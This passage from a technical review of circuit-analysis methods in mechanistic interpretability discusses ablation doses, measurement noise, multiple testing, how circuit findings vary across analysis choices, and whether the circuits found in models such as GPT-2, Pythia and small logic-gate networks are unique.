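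The neurons may still matter. Patching detects only components whose activity differs between the two prompts, so patching in values from another capital question can't detect a neuron that behaves the same way in every capital question. But Yavuz found additivity in the model's response to activations far outside the range these questions produce, which is little evidence of how the neurons' effects combine when the model distinguishes one capital from another.

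Ahmad and colleagues put different replacement values on a common scale. If a neuron has activation a on the prompt and a′ on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and m is the average of the two, then replacing its activation with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is +1 for the neuron's own value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value. Suppose a is 3 and a′ is 2. Setting the neuron to zero is then a dose of −5, three times as far from the original value as a full swap. On the partner prompt, where the two values change places, zero is a dose of +5 and exaggerates the neuron's original signal instead of removing it. Setting the neuron to zero on both prompts therefore averages two opposite interventions.

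Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and other directions, and the contributions of 68 of them were roughly linear in λ between −1 and +1. If the slope is γ, a later neuron's contribution changes by γ(λ − 1) from its value in the intact model. This change corresponds to the ablation interaction, except that the later neuron's own replacement value also shifts with the dose. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68, so their interaction is positive and grows with the distance from the original value. Two experimenters who used different doses on the same pair would therefore report different amounts of backup, much as INT depends on the distance between the clean and corrupted prompts.

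Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights. They oppose the earlier neurons' signal in the intact model and oppose it less when that signal weakens, so no dormant component has to switch on. Almost any smooth response looks linear over a short enough range, so the straight lines are better evidence against an abrupt switch than for a general linear law.

### Four runs, four sources of error

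The ablation interaction of a pair combines four measured scores. If these have independent errors of the same size, the interaction's standard error is twice that of one score. The factor is 1.4 for a single effect, which combines two scores, and 2.8 for a three-way interaction, which combines eight. Pair interactions are also often smaller than single effects, which makes them even harder to measure.

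Using the same prompts in all four runs makes the interaction estimate much less noisy, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel when the experimenter calculates the interaction for each prompt and then averages. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 1 between prompts. With a separate set of 1,000 prompts for each run, the interaction would have a standard error of 0.06. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who used the same prompt pairs throughout, detected 36 negative interactions in the IOI circuit, the weakest of which was one-sixteenth the size of that standard error. Random replacement values also need to be reused across runs, and coupled sampling extends the idea to whole contexts. When Gong and colleagues used random replacements, they drew one for each head and reused it with and without the name movers.

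Rounding also limits which interactions an experiment can detect. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, where logits often lie. This was too coarse for the effects of single neurons in the capital study, so Yavuz repeated it in a more precise format. A companion experiment on two-step questions stayed in bfloat16 because of memory limits. For that experiment, Yavuz remeasured 30 subsets per question with a different batch size, which should make no difference, and took the largest discrepancy as the noise floor, which ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits across models. A pair counted as interacting only if its interaction exceeded both three times this floor and 5% of the whole group's effect. With a floor of 0.5, the test would miss any interaction below 1.5 logits, so the small number of interacting pairs it found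 doesn't show that the effects were additive.

### Testing thousands of pairs

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. If none of them interacted, a test at the 5% level would flag about 515. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A pair's estimated interaction then has to be about 4.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% but misses many real interactions.

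A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the flagged results. The usual procedure sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/n, and accepts that result and all those before it. Ahmad and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate at 5% for their slopes, so about three of the 68 accepted slopes should be false. Six more narrowly missed the cutoff.

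Very few interactions in a nonlinear network are exactly zero, so with enough prompts even a negligible one will pass a significance test. An experimenter should therefore also decide in advance how large an interaction has to be to matter. The largest values in a long list tend to be overestimates, because picking the largest favors those that chance has inflated. Measuring the selected pairs again on held-out prompts removes this bias.

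Testing on held-out data can't correct a badly chosen intervention, though. The capital neurons passed that test because zeroing them has the same effect on new questions as on old ones.

### Many reasonable analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the results of circuit searches depend on choices that a competent analyst could defend. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, which is of little use if a second analyst with the same model and tools would reach a different account. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. The settings varied were the search objective, ablation method, corrupted prompts, score, size threshold, prompt template and sample of prompts.

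Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement, which gave its size class and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, a widely distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41% of the analyses, and the next, a sparse circuit in late layers, from 28%. Fixing any one choice helped only somewhat:

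| Choice held fixed | Pairs of analyses that disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Score | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt template | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The last row matters most for interpreting the headline figure. Much of the disagreement arises because the settings produced circuits of very different sizes, from 10 to 10,000 edges. The median pair had only 4% of its combined edges in common, but size differences also affect this overlap: a 10-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 10,000-edge circuit would share only 0.1%. About 18% of pairs combine circuits of these two sizes.

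The remaining 27.1% is a fairer estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where the computation happens. Random circuits of the same sizes would disagree on 38.2% of pairs, so the searches do only somewhat better than chance. The 27.1% also depends on the mix of analyses. One of the four scores supplied 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%, because the threshold rule rejected most circuits for the other three. The study also covers only one model and one task, and most of its searches rely on gradient approximations rather than full ablations.

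The sample of prompts made almost no difference, so collecting more data would not have settled the disagreement. Mahale proposes that anyone who makes a claim about a circuit should list the defensible settings and report what share of them support the claim. Mahale didn't test interactions between pairs, but the same check would take little compute, because each combination of score and replacement value needs only four runs per pair. An experimenter could then report how often the interaction keeps its sign.

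## Is the set of components found the only one that would do?

Mahale's analyses disagreed partly because they used different settings, but different circuits can also pass the same test when every setting is the same. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, under the model's assumptions, allow only one value for each parameter. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extend the term to explanations of neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. Rival explanations either propose different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

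### Redundancy is enough

In the OR model, a search for the smallest sufficient circuit has two correct answers, A alone and B alone, which share no components. The number of answers grows quickly with the number of redundant parts. If a computation has ten steps and either of two components can perform each step, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, smallest sufficient circuits.

Whether the answer is unique also depends on the question. Some experiments look for a set that can do the task alone, and others for a set whose removal stops the task:

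| The behaviour needs | Smallest sets that are enough alone | Smallest sets whose removal stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| A and B | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| A and B, or C and D | {A, B}, {C, D} | {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C}, {B, D} |

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute exclusive-or. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, so it is small enough to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit by itself, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that made no errors on the validation data.

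They then asked which logic gate each neuron in these circuits could be computing. They worked forwards from the inputs and listed, for each neuron, every way of dividing its activations into zeros and ones that was consistent with the neurons feeding it. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm. Exclusive-or can be computed in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For two candidate formulas, they looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They accepted a placement if swapping in an intermediate value from another input always had the same effect on the formula's output as the matching swap had on the network's output. They found 159 such placements, including some for each formula.

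Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on networks trained to compute a single logic gate. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from formulas. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

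Méloux and colleagues included every working circuit in these counts, not only the smallest, so the same circuit could be counted again with a superfluous connection added. Widening the layers also raises the number of connections from 10 to 40, and so the number of possible subsets from about a thousand to about a trillion. But they left out the densest circuits to save time, so the true counts are higher. They found that preferring sparse circuits did not narrow the set to one.

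Training a network of fixed size to compute more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is some reason to expect fewer alternatives in a network with less spare capacity, but larger networks can also have them. In one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be joined to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

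### From "Scar" to "Simba"

Nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits this way, but a group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets. Yavuz used such groups in the study of capital cities, and also to examine a type of demonstration that had recently attracted attention.

The example came from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. It gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is the villain, Scar. Removing 18 neurons related to the film made the model answer "Simba", the hero, and lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The experiment shows that the group matters. As Yavuz points out, it doesn't show whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether a different group would have the same effect.

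Yavuz wrote 20 similar questions for three smaller models and didn't test those 18 neurons. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering it takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. The models got nearly all the separate facts right but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly and with a large enough margin, measured as the logit of the final answer minus the logit of the intermediate one.

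For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In this example, the answer flips if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar". Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
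| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest flipping subset for *The Lion King* | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Smallest flipping subset, median and range | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Variation explained by adding single effects (R²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope of the additive fit | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
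| Pairs with an interaction above the threshold | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

Patching the whole group was never necessary to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 flipped cases, patching either of two separate parts was enough. The model needs both parts intact to answer "Scar" (an AND), and new activations in either part are enough to produce "Simba" (an OR). The two parts are not backups for each other, because if either could have maintained "Scar" without the other, patching only one of them would have left the answer unchanged.

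Separate flipping subsets don't require any interaction between neurons either. Suppose the margin is 2 logits and each of four neurons lowers it by 1.5 when patched. Any two of them flip the answer, so there are six smallest flipping subsets even though the effects are additive. With a margin of 5, all four are needed and the subset is unique. Yavuz's results follow this pattern, with separate flipping subsets in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, but the arithmetic is an independent reason to expect the difference.

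The slopes of about 0.8 mean that subsets typically had about 20% less effect than the sum of their neurons' single effects. The small number of strong pair interactions is consistent with this. Twelve neurons form 66 pairs, so a 20% shortfall spread evenly over them would be only 0.3% of the summed effects per pair, far below Yavuz's threshold.

Yavuz also checked how specific the groups are. Patching a group chosen for one question lowered the margin by 152% to 189% on that question, but the same kind of patch lowered it by a median of only 9% to 18% on other questions, depending on the model. However, patching the group with activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the margin, so much of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar", which doesn't require any information about Simba.

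The alternatives also all come from one group of 12 neurons. Yavuz selected these neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, so the group could be missing neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the logits and didn't check what text they make the model write.

### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits across a whole model. (This is a different Chen from the one who classified edges as AND, OR and ADDER.) They searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by learning which edges to keep, with all other edges set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same edges again.

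The two IOI circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500. Each gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test sentence. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total, about twice as many as two random sets of the same sizes would share. For eight other tasks, the edge overlap was between 5% and 11%. The two IOI circuits overlap more in their components, sharing 64% of the combined total.

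Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several separate mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. Their removal test casts doubt on this. Deleting the first circuit lowers accuracy to 46%, slightly below chance, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remain. Deleting the second has almost the same effect. If the two circuits were independent routes to the answer, the model should still be able to do the task after losing one of them. It seems that the 96 edges the circuits share are essential, or that the rest of the damaged model interferes with the remaining circuit.

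Other results suggest a shared core. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but these 11 alone gave an accuracy above 90%. Chen and colleagues then reduced them to three edges, which gave an accuracy of 86.7%. These three run from the input to MLP0, from MLP0 to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With nothing feeding its query and key, it should attend equally to every position. It would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. The three edges probably solve the task this way, but the intact model doesn't, because ablating head 10.7 there improves the answer. A circuit judged by accuracy alone can therefore pass even if it gets the right answer by a different method from the model's.

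Chen and colleagues argue that even this core has no indispensable edge. Removing any one of its three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This large interaction is puzzling because the three edges form a chain. Removing one should already break the chain, so removing a second can matter only through the other connections of MLP0 or head 10.7.

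The core also depends on how broadly the task is defined. When Chen and colleagues forbade all three edges, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. They did find working circuits without those edges when they searched separately for each order in which the two names can appear.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. A model has so many subsets of edges that some very different subsets must have nearly the same effect on the output. The proof assumes that the edges' effects are approximately additive. It also counts only one removable part per attention head or MLP layer, which makes 156 in GPT-2 small. These form 2¹⁵⁶ subsets, so the counting argument can't guarantee a match once an experimenter measures 156 or more outputs, such as one score on each of 156 prompts.

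### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found circuits with different edges but concluded that they carry out the same computation. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture. They used three samples of prompts for each combination of model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

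In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 39% of their combined edges on average, and two from different bands shared 37%. Most of the variation between circuits therefore came from repeating the search on new samples, rather than from differences in how the model handles rare and common words.

Edges that appeared in the circuits of only one band were also useful for the others. Adding them to the edges common to all conditions produced an accuracy gain on other bands that was 81% to 97% of the gain on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges common to all five recovered much less, 14% in the largest model. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit therefore discards too much when the search can return any of several substitutes.

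Good performance across bands doesn't by itself show that two circuits use the same mechanism. In an OR model, a circuit containing only A and one containing only B would both work for rare and common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore also swapped the whole residual stream at the last position between bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. But they report this for the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last or nearly the last in most of the models. By then the stream largely contains the answer, so the swap would transfer the answer regardless of which mechanism had produced it.

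Their removal test is more informative. Deleting any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero, so the edges found only in other circuits couldn't take over. Together, this result and the success of the edges that most circuits share favour one mechanism with some interchangeable edges over several complete mechanisms.

They also checked that their method can detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that these two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

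### What follows for the explanation?

If an explanation is meant to describe how a model produces its answer, rival algorithms can't all be correct, and passing the usual tests is weak evidence for any of them, as the three-edge circuit illustrates. This objection would be strongest if rival circuits that pass the same tests made different predictions about new ablations, because at least one would be wrong about the model. If their predictions agreed on everything anyone could measure, the choice between them might not matter. Méloux and colleagues compare this case to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different quantities but make the same predictions. They add that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

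Stricter criteria might instead rule out most of the alternative circuits. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for this using EdgePruning. When circuits only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits shared 6% of their edges. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the additional shared edges preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with choosing the name. If so, the circuits overlap more but don't explain the task any better.

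Completeness is a more relevant requirement. In the OR model, {A, B} is the only set that produces the behaviour on its own and whose removal from the model stops it. But when the behaviour needs either both A and B or both C and D, any three of the four components pass both tests, so four sets tie for the smallest. Wang and colleagues' original completeness test compares the circuit with the model after each possible removal of the circuit's components from both. Only the set of all four components passes. This answer is unique because it includes every substitute, but confirming it requires testing every subset.

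Adding criteria can also leave no circuit that meets them all. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) propose that a circuit should be consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. They tested six tasks in five models, using two gradient-based methods to score components. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

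With that same method, when circuits were made of heads and MLP layers, components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 89% of each example's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. When circuits were made of neurons, this difference was 29.4 points, but recurring neurons typically made up only 4% of an example's circuit. Li and Subramani found no level of detail at which circuits were both consistent across a task's examples and specific to that task.

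Another response is to accept that a redundant model has several sufficient sets and report them all. Once the experimenter has fixed the components, the score and the ablation, each subset has only one value of v, so the list of smallest sufficient sets is uniquely determined, even if it contains several sets. The 64 runs on the vowel neurons in Llama are enough to write out that list for six neurons. For a whole model, the experimenter would have to report a summary instead, such as how often each edge appears in repeated searches.

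Such a summary describes the model only if the variety among the circuits found comes from the model and not from the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues say the variety could come from noise in the search, from several minimal circuits for one computation, or from independent pathways in the model. They have direct evidence for the first two, but say that only ablating several circuits could establish the third.

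The two IOI circuits from Chen and colleagues could be tested this way in three runs, all of which would keep the 96 shared edges. One run would delete the 1,062 edges found only in the first circuit, another the 1,193 found only in the second, and the last both sets. If the model could still do the task after each separate deletion but not after the joint one, the two sets would be causally redundant, and reporting both circuits would be right. If it could still do the task after all three, neither set would be necessary, and the search probably chose many of those edges arbitrarily. If it failed after either separate deletion, the other circuit could not replace the deleted edges in the full model, even though it can do the task by itself.
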